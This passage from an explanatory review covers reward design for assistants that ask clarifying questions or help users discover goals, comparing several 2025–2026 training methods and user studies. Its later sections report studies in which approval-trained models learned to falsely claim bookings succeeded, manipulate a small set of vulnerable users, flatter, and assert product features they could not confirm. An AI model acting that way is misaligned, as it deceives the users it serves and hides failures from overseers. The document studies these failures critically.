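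On code location, training on task success alone raised the F1 score by 18 points but left question quality slightly below where it started. The full reward produced much better questions, with an F1 score only about half a point lower. This is the best argument for penalizing effort in the reward.

The two user-related rewards conflicted on code location, where question quality was highest without the preference reward. This may be because some preferences, such as wanting at least three questions, lead the agent to ask more than it needs to. On the research task, the preference reward barely affected question quality.

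A smaller experiment shows how the penalties and bonuses affect the number of questions. Here "good" means low-effort.

| Effort reward | Questions per conversation | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonuses | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

Penalties removed most of the bad questions but also more than two thirds of the good ones, and the bonuses brought back only some of those. Sun and colleagues do not report task scores for this experiment, so it is unclear whether losing those questions affected task performance.

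The trained agent also learned when to ask, at least in this environment. It asked at least one question in every conversation that began with a vague software prompt, up from 50% before training, and still seldom asked after a precise one. But a prompt of 11 words is easy to tell from one of 194. Recognising a single missing detail in a long request is harder, and this result is only weak evidence that the agent can do it.

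### Who decides what counts as effort

GPT-5-Nano's effort labels determined both the reward in training and the question-quality score in testing. A higher score therefore shows that the agent learned to ask questions that GPT-5-Nano labels as easy, which may differ from those a person finds easy. Sun and colleagues report, as their main result, an average gain of 16.7 points over the untrained model across six measures. About three quarters of that gain comes from the four measures of question quality and preference, which closely resemble the reward.

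They also tested the trained agent on code location with four other models playing the user. Its F1 score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but question quality ranged from 74.9 with GPT-4o to 89.5 with GPT-5. Each new model answered the questions and classified them, so the range could reflect better answers or more lenient labels. The agent did not depend on GPT-5-Nano's replies, but without the untrained agent's scores, the test does not show how much of the gain carried over.

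On the full software task, where the agent must both locate and repair the fault, success rose from 29% to about 36% with vague prompts but fell from 55.8% to about 53% with precise ones.

A revised version of the paper adds a study in which 33 people with programming experience rated 300 sessions, covering 100 faults with each of three agents.

| Agent | Overall rating | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
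| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |
| PPP | 3.75 | 71% |
| Untrained Seed-OSS-36B | 3.45 | 70% |

The PPP agent solved barely more problems than the untrained one but got a better rating, so the difference in ratings is probably due to how it worked. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants thought the number of questions was about right in 79%.

However, it asked people more high-effort questions than the other two agents, although it had asked almost none in simulation. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a gap between simulated and real effort. Some participants complained of generic or excessive questions, and of an agent that repeated itself when they could not supply a detail. The effort would probably be greater for ordinary users, because participants could see the full problem description and the correct repair, which most people reporting a fault do not have.

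### Easy questions that are also worth asking

PPP gives the same bonus for an easy question about a trivial detail as for a question whose answer makes the task possible. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) use a reward that depends on both whether a user can answer and whether the answer is likely to help. They first hid different kinds of information from 700 versions of software problems and estimated how strongly each kind was associated with success. Error messages had the strongest estimated association, followed by implementation details, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish the order.

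CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, asks all its questions before another model starts the repair. The repairs succeeded 36.8% of the time with an average of 3.0 questions, while GPT-5 needed 5.1 questions to reach about the same rate. Like Sun and colleagues, they treat a question as answerable if the full problem description contains the answer, but they acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the description contains.

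Another option is to reward or penalize a question depending on whether the request needed one. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* adds 0.3 to the reward when the model asks about an ambiguous request and subtracts 0.3 when it asks about a clear one or doesn't ask about an ambiguous one. After training, a 7-billion-parameter model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions in a dataset on financial tables and 26% of the clear ones. Only 16% of the questions in that dataset are ambiguous, so in every 100 questions the model would ask for clarification about 14 times when it should and 22 times when it should not.

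### A limited number of questions

A developer can also avoid setting a price by limiting the number of questions. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, do this for image generation. They start from the value of a question a, given the conversation so far h:

V(a | h) = E[max_y E(U(y) | h, a, o)] − max_y E(U(y) | h)

Here o is the user's answer, y is the result the assistant produces, and U is how useful y is to the user. The formula takes the highest expected usefulness after the answer and subtracts the highest expected usefulness now. For the Lisbon hotel, this gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

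M R and colleagues create tasks in which they know what information is missing. They start with long descriptions that people wrote of photographs. A language model splits each description into at least 20 separate details and writes a yes-or-no check for each. The researchers hide between 1 and 15 details, choosing important ones more often, and a language model turns the rest into a natural request. One request describes a yellow caution sign on a pole but omits eight details, including the horse and buggy on the sign and the blue sky behind it.

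The assistant questions a simulated user who has the full description of an image, then writes its own description. Its reward is the share of hidden details that a judge finds in what it wrote, with no deduction for questions. During training, the assistant can ask at most as many questions as there are hidden details. The caution sign has eight, so a wasted question uses up a chance to recover an eighth of the reward. The limit discourages a question more when the assistant could have asked a more useful one instead.

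The researchers trained one assistant with patient users, who answer every question within the limit, and another with impatient users, who may stop earlier. For a limit of B questions, the chance that an impatient user answers no more than b is

Pr(p ≤ b) = (b / B)^1.5

With a limit of 10, about 35% of users stop after five questions or fewer. All rollouts in a group face a user with the same patience, so no rollout wins just because its user stayed longer. The reward also weights all hidden details equally, so the horse and buggy count no more than a tree in the background. This makes the training less selective than one would expect from the formula for V.

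Several choices kept training cheap. The judge read the assistant's description, so the researchers did not need to generate an image for each rollout. They trained a small set of additional weights instead of the whole 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and an inexpensive model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, both simulated the user and served as the judge. The two training runs together took about 150,000 conversations, all with the simulated user.

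### What the limit taught and what it did not

The table gives the percentage of hidden details that each assistant recovered on 78 new photographs, where k is the number of hidden details.

| Assistant | No questions | k questions, patient user | k questions, impatient user | Up to 2k questions, impatient user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 14.8 | 27.7 | about 28 | about 13 |
| Trained with patient users | 13.6 | 78.2 | 69.1 | 61.9 |
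| Trained with impatient users | 18.2 | 76.4 | 65.9 | 57.7 |

Training hardly improved the assistants' performance when they could not ask questions, so the gains came from the questions they asked. Assistants that practiced with impatient users had no advantage in helping such users.

In the last column, the assistant decided when to stop and could ask twice as many questions, yet it recovered less. Both trained assistants tended to stop too soon. This is unsurprising because in training they asked questions until the limit or the user ended the conversation, so they never had to decide whether another question was worthwhile. Training with a limit teaches an assistant what to ask, but the assistant also needs practice deciding when to stop.

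The patient-trained assistant also got more from its questions by usually asking about a topic, such as what to include in the background, without naming a particular property. The simulated user was supposed to reveal one detail at a time, but 31% of its answers to this assistant contained at least two hidden details. M R and colleagues argue that this is not simply exploitation, since the user volunteered only 1% of the details without being asked about them or their topic, but broad questions still drew out more than the one-detail rule was meant to allow.

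### Fewer questions, more words

M R and colleagues then had 76 people recreate photographs in 456 rounds. They used the untrained assistant in half the rounds and the patient-trained one in the other half. In each round, participants wrote a request, answered up to 15 questions and could stop at any time. The similarity gain is how much closer the final image came to the photograph than an image made from the participant's first request, on a scale where identical images score 1.

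| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in image similarity | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |

The gain in similarity nearly doubled but remained small, partly because participants' first requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words. Participants answered about two fewer questions per round, but each question was about 21 words longer and each answer about 17 words longer. Rounds with the same number of questions took about as long with either assistant, so participants saved time by answering fewer questions.

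People may have stopped earlier because they had already conveyed what mattered, as the researchers suggest, or because long questions were tiring. The researchers did not ask participants how much effort they felt they had made or how satisfied they were. The study also compared the trained assistant only with the untrained one, so an instruction to ask broader questions might achieve much of the same effect. Participants had the photograph in front of them throughout, so they never had to work out what they wanted.

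The result also depends on how one counts the burden. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) sets the price by words instead of questions. Each user states how many words they are willing to write (B_user) and read (B_agent) per message, and only the excess costs anything:

C = max(0, w_user − B_user) / B_user + max(0, w_agent − B_agent) / B_agent

If a user is willing to read 25 words and write 15 per exchange, a 40-word question that needs a 24-word answer gets a penalty of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, while a 12-word question with an 8-word answer gets none. Three of the long exchanges therefore get a total penalty of 3.6 and five of the short ones get 0, whereas a fixed penalty per question would penalize the five short ones more. But fifty short exchanges would also get 0, so a developer who uses this formula still needs to limit the number of questions.

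## Rewarding help for users who have not yet formed a goal

Penalties and limits teach an assistant to choose among questions that the user can answer. They don't help the essay writer who wanted "a unique tone" but could not say which. However easy the assistant's question was to answer, the assistant learned nothing from asking it, but each draft the writer rejected narrowed down the tone.

DiscoverLLM (Kim et al., ICML 2026), a training method, rewards an assistant for replies that make a user's vague wish more specific. It draws on research into design, writing and choice. Kim and colleagues cite the design theorist Donald Schön for the view that people find out what they need by making things and examining them. *Writing as Problem Solving* (Hayes and Flower, 1980) reports that writers may change their goals as a result of writing. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews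 experiments suggesting that people often construct a preference when they are asked for it.

### Building a tree from a finished work

A transcript does not show what a user would have come to want, so Kim and colleagues start from a finished story, article or drawing and work backwards. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 does this in four steps:

1. It lists the specific requirements that the work meets, such as "includes a tabby cat". Kim and colleagues call these intents.
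2. It makes the list more general in stages, for example from "tabby cat" to "cat" to "pet", and drops some intents along the way.
3. It arranges all the versions in trees, with the general intents at the top and the specific ones below.
4. It writes a short opening request that mentions only some of the top intents.

Each work yields between five and six trees on average, covering aspects such as subject and tone, with about 27 intents in total. Crowdworkers checked 314 pairs of neighbouring intents. In 86% of pairs, both intents concerned the same aspect of the work, and in 85% of those, the lower intent was meaningfully more specific, so about 73% of pairs passed both checks. Kim and colleagues argue that the faulty pairs affect every assistant equally. These pairs can still distort the reward, because a reply may earn two points for what amounts to one intent.

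### What the simulated user can say

Each intent is undiscovered, emerging or discovered, and its state limits what the simulated user may say about it. These are the limits for the intent "includes a pet", when the user already knows that the poem should have an animal in it:

| State | What the user can say | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered | Which known aspect feels wrong, with no direction | "Not sure about the animal" |
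| Emerging | A vague hint at the direction | "Maybe a smaller animal?" |
| Discovered | The requirement itself | "I want it to be a pet" |

Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, plays the user and checks each reply against the tree. An intent is immediately marked as discovered if the reply explicitly asks about it or contains a draft that satisfies it, which Kim and colleagues call direct engagement. For example, "Would you like a cat?" counts, but "What kind of pet?" is too general. If a reply offers several options, only one has to match.

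Tangential engagement means offering something related that does not match, such as a dog when the intent is a cat. Each intent has a threshold drawn at random between 0 and 1, and n near misses in a reply produce a score of

score = 0.25 × n

If the score exceeds the threshold, the intent advances by one state and the threshold resets to its original value. Otherwise, the threshold drops by the score, so scores that fall short add up from one turn to the next.

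### Animal, pet, cat

The reward for a reply is the number of newly discovered intents minus a penalty for length:

R = (|Iₜ₊₁| − |Iₜ|) − min(λ × max(0, L − τ), 1)

Iₜ is the set of intents discovered before the reply, and L is the reply's length in tokens. The penalty rate λ is 0.001. The penalty-free allowance τ is 250 tokens when the rewards are used to select training examples and 500 when GRPO trains on the rewards directly.

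Suppose the tree runs from "animal" to "pet" to "cat", and the user asks for a poem with an animal in it. "Animal" is discovered from the start, so it earns no reward. The threshold for "pet" is 0.6, and the allowance is 250 tokens.

| Turn | Assistant's reply | Effect on the tree | Reward | User's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A poem about a wolf, 300 tokens | One near miss lowers the threshold for "pet" to 0.35 | 0 − 0.05 = −0.05 | "Not sure about the animal" |
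| 2 | Two openings, about a cow and a whale, 200 tokens | Two near misses score 0.5, so "pet" is emerging | 0 | "Maybe a smaller animal?" |
| 3 | Three openings, about a dog, a rabbit and a cat, 280 tokens | "Pet" and "cat" are discovered | 2 − 0.03 = 1.97 | "The cat one" |

The reply on turn 2 helped the user give a useful hint, but it earned the same reward as a short open question that achieved nothing. The reward counts only discovered intents, so, like other per-turn rewards, it undervalues replies that help uncover intents later.

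The two points on turn 3 depend on how the simulator checks intents. Kim and colleagues' formal definition makes "cat" available only after "pet" is discovered, so discovering "cat" would take another turn. But their detailed procedure checks the lower intents as soon as the one above passes, so a single draft can uncover a whole branch. A poem about a cat on turn 1 would have earned two points by luck.

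The rules also favour long lists of options. Wrong options are penalised only for their length, and the penalty stops growing at 1,250 tokens. Four near misses score 1, which is enough to advance any intent. After two such replies, the simulated user can ask for a cat without having seen one. Few people would reliably discover that they wanted a cat by rejecting eight other animals, although people do learn from what they reject.

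### Results with simulated users

To create training data, Kim and colleagues had two models reply at each turn: GPT-4o-mini without special instructions and GPT-4.1 with instructions to explore ideas with the user. The reply with the higher reward became the chosen one, and the conversation continued from it. Because the reward is available immediately, this method doesn't need the simulated continuations that CollabLLM uses. A five-turn conversation cost about 19 US cents, mostly for building the trees. GPT-4.1 wrote the chosen reply in 54% to 73% of turns, depending on the domain, so the trained models may have improved partly by imitating a stronger model.

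The three domains were stories, news articles and SVG drawings, which are pictures written as code. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then tested them in five-turn conversations on 100 new works per domain. The first number in each cell below is the discovery score, the percentage of intents discovered, excluding those that every model or no model discovered. This exclusion makes the differences between models look larger. The second number is the percentage of the most specific intents that the final work satisfied, according to GPT-5.1.

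| Model | Stories | Articles | Drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 38.2 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 36.0 | 45.6 / 32.5 |
| Llama, prompted | 37.7 / 26.4 | 43.6 / 33.5 | 40.0 / 30.9 |
| CollabLLM (Llama) | 37.3 / 28.0 | 45.8 / 33.7 | 43.0 / 29.9 |
| Llama, imitation then DPO | 42.4 / 28.4 | 49.0 / 35.9 | 51.6 / 37.0 |
| Qwen, untrained | 35.2 / 30.4 | 40.7 / 33.7 | 47.0 / 32.0 |
| Qwen, prompted | 39.0 / 30.8 | 41.3 / 33.8 | 47.0 / 35.6 |
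| Qwen, imitation, DPO, then GRPO | 45.2 / 33.7 | 48.2 / 35.5 | 48.7 / 38.6 |

The fully trained Qwen model beat both Qwen baselines on all six measures. The results for Llama were mixed. On stories, DPO after imitation gave the best discovery score, but the finished stories satisfied fewer intents than the untrained model's. Kim and colleagues calculated the improvement on each measure using whichever trained version scored best on it, so the 11% gains in discovery and satisfaction they report for Llama on stories come from different models.

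CollabLLM discovered less than untrained Llama in every domain. Kim and colleagues attribute this to CollabLLM mainly asking clarifying questions, which these simulated users cannot answer. Prompting had the same effect on Llama, while prompted Qwen offered concrete options and did better. The simulator's rules make this result likely, so it is weak evidence about which method suits real users. A fairer comparison used a re-creation of CollabLLM's own document test, in which the simulated user has a complete goal from the start. BLEU scores, which range from 0 to 1, were 0.274 for DiscoverLLM, 0.239 for untrained Llama and 0.214 for CollabLLM, though the test used only 50 articles.

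Training also changed how often the assistants offered a single draft rather than options or questions. Untrained Qwen offered a single draft on every turn in 91% of three-turn sequences on stories. After imitation training alone, it offered options or questions on all three turns in 43% of sequences and was slow to settle on anything. The version with the highest discovery score had the most even mix of the two approaches.

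Kim and colleagues tested whether the gains depend on their simulator by replacing Gemini with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, by showing the user every tree at once, and by tripling the weight of near misses. The trained Llama model still beat the best baseline by about three to four points each time. All these versions kept the trees and the rule about what the user can say, so they did not test the main assumptions. In another experiment, training without the length penalty raised Qwen's average discovery score from 46.6 to 48.7 and lengthened its output by only 2%, so the penalty did little to shorten its replies.

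### The study with 75 people

The 75 participants each wrote a story, a poem or a personal essay with untrained Qwen, prompted Qwen or a DiscoverLLM version of Qwen. They picked a topic from a list but did not otherwise prepare, so they were more likely to start without a clear goal than participants in the CollabLLM study, who first made notes. Everyone exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant.

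With DiscoverLLM, 84% of participants rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% with the untrained model and 72% with the prompted one. If the three groups were equal in size, these percentages are 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, so DiscoverLLM led the untrained model by one person. Kim and colleagues also report that DiscoverLLM users were more satisfied with their finished writing, gave higher ratings early in the conversation, and finished at least as quickly as the other groups, with less variation in completion time. These results favor DiscoverLLM, but the groups are too small to establish a difference in satisfaction.

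Participants said untrained Qwen followed commands but repeated itself and made only minor revisions. They said the prompted version gave them new ideas but "wasted time" before starting to write. Some said DiscoverLLM had anticipated what they were thinking. Others found its options "overwhelming" or "a bit standardised", and one complained that it deleted an idea they had asked it to adjust.

### Are preferences found or made?

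The trees are built on the assumption that the finished work shows what its user wanted all along. But a poet who chose a cat because it rhymed might have been equally happy with a dog, which the simulated user would treat as a mistake. And if writing changes the writer's goals, as Hayes and Flower found, the finished work shows only the final goals, some of which may not have existed at the start.

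The simulated user also never drops an intent once it is discovered. Kim and colleagues checked this against their 75 human conversations and found a reversal in four, such as a change from free verse to rhyme. They may have missed some, because they reviewed only the likely reversals flagged by a language model. They argue that allowing reversals would only make the task harder. It would also require a different reward, because replacing free verse with rhyme leaves the number of intents unchanged, so an assistant that helped a user realise that free verse was a mistake would earn nothing.

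The most serious doubt is whether users have a preference for the assistant to discover. Slovic describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino where gamblers chose between two bets. One gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, the other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79, and both carried a risk of losing chips. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet then set a higher selling price on the other. If people rank two options differently depending on how they are asked, an assistant has no single ranking to uncover.

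Consumer researchers disagree about the extent to which people construct their preferences. Simonson, in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that people often do, but argues that much of the evidence reflects their difficulty in judging absolute values and trade-offs. *The Synthesis of Preference*, a commentary on his argument, says he considers inherent preferences, including dormant ones, common and important. DiscoverLLM makes a similar assumption. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) replies that the idea of an inherent preference is unclear and that constructed preferences can also be stable. The low number of reversals in the 75 conversations therefore does not show that the preferences existed beforehand.

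This matters for training because rewarding an assistant for each specific wish a user forms can reward steering the user. Suppose a user has no preference among pets and adopts whatever a finished poem contains. One assistant writes a poem about a cat indoors at night, and the user now wants all three details. Another assistant offers openings about a cat, a dog and a parrot, and the user picks the parrot. If each new wish earned a point, the first assistant would get three points and the second would get one, although the second gave the user more choice.

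Kim and colleagues answer that their simulator models discovery, so an assistant can reveal only what users are already disposed to want. This is correct within training, because each simulated user's tree is fixed in advance and the assistant earns nothing for offering a cat when the tree contains a parrot. But an assistant trained this way learns to show the options that appear most often in the trees. If cats are more common than parrots, it will tend to offer cats, and a real user with no preference may leave with a cat poem and feel understood. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant has more influence over users who begin with no direction at all, but they leave that case to future work.

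DiscoverLLM provides some protection because it tends to offer several smaller options rather than a complete, polished draft, which people find hard to move away from. The satisfaction ratings cannot show whether this is enough, since a user would probably be pleased either way. Nielsen's *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects* discusses Google DeepMind research on advanced users who discover their goals by experimenting with AI, but watching people settle on a goal does not show whether they discovered one they already had or created a new one.

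An experiment could separate the two more directly. Researchers could randomly assign different first options to people with the same vague request and see whether their final wishes follow those options. A week later, they could also ask participants to choose between their finished piece and a good alternative they had not seen.

If the first options shape what people want, the assistant is like a doctor explaining treatments to an undecided patient. Slovic reports philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that such a doctor helps construct the patient's preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient. MacLean gives no simple rules for doing this, and DiscoverLLM's reward has no term for it.

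## Using the simulated user's satisfaction as the reward

DiscoverLLM's reward needs a tree of intents, and most other rewards for unstated goals need a similar record, such as a card or a reference solution. A developer who starts from ordinary chats usually has only the messages, but can instead score how pleased the user is.

An outcome score R(τ, g) depends on whether the conversation served the hidden goal g, and a satisfaction score depends on what the user thinks of the assistant at the time. The two agree when the user can see whether the work is right. But a user who needs a hotel with a lift may be satisfied with a booking before finding out whether the hotel has one.

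One way to estimate satisfaction is from the user's next message. Under the labelling rules in *WildReward* (2026), an enthusiastic follow-up question counts as positive, while "Okay, next question" is neutral. If the message is unclear, the labeller can rate the assistant's reply directly, but the label is then the labeller's opinion rather than the user's. This is a serious limitation because most messages are unclear. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the WildChat conversations it labelled, 14% of users' follow-up messages criticised the assistant, 1% praised it, and 85% did neither.

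### A rating before each message

Naous and colleagues train a simulated user to write a private assessment of the assistant before it writes the user's next message. The assessment, which they call a latent evaluation state, has five entries:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Internal thought | A first-person comment on the assistant's reply |
| Instruction followed | Yes, no or partially |
| Rating | From 1 (bad) to 5 (perfect) |
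| Reaction | Critique, praise or neutral |
| Feedback | Two to five words, only for a critique or praise |

In one conversation, a user wants help with a browser extension. The assistant's useful instructions get a satisfaction rating of 5, but in the next message the user only asks for an example file. The rating captures satisfaction that the user does not express in the message.

If c is the conversation up to the assistant's latest reply, z the assessment and u the user's next message, the simulator models

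P(z, u | c) = P(z | c) × P(u | z, c)

The assistant sees u but never z. During training, the rating inside z can serve as the turn reward, so the developer doesn't need a separate judge.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the 238,636 training assessments. It read each real conversation, including the user's next message, and inferred what the user had probably thought. The assessments are one model's guesses, since nobody asked the WildChat users how satisfied they were.

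Naous and colleagues therefore also compared the simulators' ratings with those people gave in 909 conversations about maths and document writing. The correlation was 0.38 for their simulator with 4 billion parameters, against 0.24 for an untrained model of the same size told to act as a user. With 27 billion parameters, the figures were 0.38 and 0.34, too close to establish a difference. A simulator with a correlation of 0.38 does better than guessing but still ranks many conversations wrongly.

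### Replacing the judge

The researchers then trained a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO in three-turn conversations. Either the simulator or an outside judge with 14 billion parameters rated each turn, and the reward was the average rating. For example, ratings of 2, 4 and 5 gave a reward of 3.67.

The assistants were tested on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real chats, each with a checklist of requirements. The table gives the share of requirements met and the computation used for reinforcement learning, in units of 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

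| Simulated user (4B) | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained assistant) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Role-played | Outside judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
| Role-played | Simulator's rating | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Fine-tuned, no assessments | Outside judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Outside judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Fine-tuned, with assessments | Simulator's rating | 41.4% | 2.45 |

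Using the simulator's own rating cut computation by 55% without loss in quality. The five trained assistants scored within two points of each other, and a single assistant's score varied by up to about one point across repeated samples. The table is therefore good evidence that the judge was unnecessary in this set-up, but only weak evidence that fine-tuning the simulator helped. Labelling the conversations and training the simulator also required extra resources.

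When a smaller judge with 3 billion parameters provided the reward, the assistant met only 34.8% of requirements, although the simulator's own ratings came from a model of similar size. This may be because the simulator is told the user's general aim, while the judge is described as seeing only the conversation. But Naous and colleagues also call their judge baselines equivalent to Suh and colleagues' method, in which the judges do see the user's aim. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether satisfaction can match a judge that knows the hidden goal.

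It also doesn't fully test the case where no goal is written down, because the simulator was given an aim in every training run. A simulator trained without an aim can still produce ratings. For the 4-billion-parameter model, these ratings had a correlation of 0.35 with Gemini's reconstructed ratings, compared with 0.39 when the simulator was trained with an aim.

WildBench measures the quality of one reply, and the assistant has no user to question, so the results provide little evidence about whether rewarding satisfaction teaches an assistant to ask. The rating scale may even discourage questions. A 4 means that the assistant performed the task and a 3 means that it missed a few minor things, but no level describes a reply that asks a useful question. If Ruth gives a question a 3 and the correct booking that follows a 5, the average is 4, while an immediate booking that only looks correct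 gets a 5.

Gemini's instructions limited the simulated user's internal thoughts to things a person could check by glancing at the reply. This makes the simulator more realistic, since few people verify everything an assistant tells them. But a false statement about a lift does not lower the assistant's reward if it sounds plausible.

### What approval rewarded in practice

Products that learn from users' reactions have already had problems. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot trained to attract "Love" reactions. In the version that gave these reactions the most weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because users had often reacted with "Love" to affectionate farewells.

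*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of 15 versions of a social chatbot, reports a similar failure. A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual 50% to 65%. In a live test, however, the depth of users' engagement fell by 2.9%. The higher predicted approval therefore did not increase even engagement, which is a poor measure of whether a chatbot serves its users. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

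### Williams and colleagues' simulated users

The failures can be much worse than a repeated farewell. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with prior safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of training, the new version held more conversations and received more ratings. The experiment had four settings:

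| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a ticket | An apparently successful booking, since users couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the trip |
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user taking the risk and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
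| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this was unrealistic for therapy-style conversations, so they made most users in those conversations independent people who disliked harmful advice. Only 2% were dependent on the assistant and would reward such advice. The trained assistant learned to recognise these users from details of their background and behaved harmfully only with them.

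Having mostly sensible users does not protect the vulnerable ones if the assistant can tell the two groups apart, because the assistant gets the most reward by treating each group differently. Random checks can also easily miss the problem. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added examples from safety datasets, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the assistant's scores on standard safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Even without this remedy, tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no change after training.

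They then used GPT-4o-mini to screen conversations, and either excluded the harmful ones from training or used them as examples of what to avoid. Screening often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to recognise as harmful.

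No real people took part, and the researchers concede that some of the feedback was unrealistic, such as that from users who always enjoyed the risky choice. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how often this happens in products.

### Approval ratings in 2025 and 2026

Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but those models also date from 2024. For newer systems, the evidence comes from real users' ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 interactions that Claude.ai users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Three kinds of conversation each received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation: those that could distort the user's beliefs, those in which the user handed value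 judgments to the assistant, and those in which the user handed over personal decisions.

Users gave lower ratings when they noticed harm. They rated conversations well below average when they had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. But they still rated conversations above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. These are correlations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

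Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people prefer. It was the same size as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to invite harmful deference. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not substantially change the share of harmful replies. This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, but developers could not rely on the preference model to remove the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, cites OpenAI's withdrawal of overly flattering updates as further evidence that the problem is not rare.

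Training with simulated users could make this worse, since they tend to give more positive feedback than people do, and *PRISM-X* (2026) found them more sycophantic.

### Before and after a night in Lisbon

Suppose Ruth told the assistant that she needs a guesthouse with a lift. The cheapest guesthouse costs €85, but its listing doesn't mention a lift. Another costs €100 and confirms that it has one. One version of the assistant books the €85 guesthouse and assures Ruth that it has a lift. A second version tells her that the cheaper guesthouse's listing doesn't mention a lift and asks whether she would pay €15 more to be sure of having one. She agrees, slightly annoyed. With the first version, Ruth arrives to find that her room is on the third floor and there is no lift.

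| Assistant's action | Rating after the conversation | Rating after the stay |
|---|---|---|
| Confident booking | 5 | 1 |
| Honest question, then the €100 room | 3 | 4 |

If GRPO compares these two rollouts using the first ratings, the mean is 4, so the false assurance is one point above it and the question one point below. With the later ratings, the mean is 2.5, and the question is 1.5 points above it.

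The confident booking could also turn out well. Let p be the probability that the cheaper guesthouse has a lift, and suppose that if it does, Ruth would still give the booking a 5 after her stay. The booking's expected later rating is 5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 4p, which is below the 4 for asking the question whenever p is less than 0.75. The rating straight after the conversation is 5 whatever p is, so it gives the assistant no reason to find out whether there is a lift.

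### Feedback with hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose asking for feedback only after the evaluator has seen a simulated outcome. Let z be the user's state of mind after the conversation and s the true state of the world. U(s, z) is how useful the user's resulting choice turns out to be. Immediate feedback estimates

V_now = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from the user's beliefs b(s | z)

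Hindsight feedback estimates

V_later = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from a separate model of the world

A false assurance changes the user's beliefs and therefore V_now. Suppose a room with a lift is worth 1 to Ruth and a room without one is worth −1. If the assistant convinces her that a lift is 95% likely, V_now is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. But if only half of such guesthouses have a lift, V_later is 0. The assistant's words can affect V_later only through Ruth's choice.

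In the main experiment, an assistant advised simulated customers in an online shop. Each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could choose one of three products or none. The assistant had the table of product features, although some entries were unspecified, and the customer had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B played the customer, simulated the outcome and compared pairs of conversations, which gave 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The researchers calculated the true utility of each choice separately:

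- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product did not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

When Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero. Both rose when they trained it on hindsight feedback instead. Training on immediate feedback also reduced true utility in restaurant recommendations and course advice.

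*Machine Bullshit*, a follow-up by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), reports how training on immediate satisfaction changed Llama-3-8B's claims about products. When the feature a customer wanted was unspecified, the model claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the table showed that the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal probability estimates changed less than its claims, which suggests that it had mainly stopped reporting what it could infer.

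### The test with 200 people

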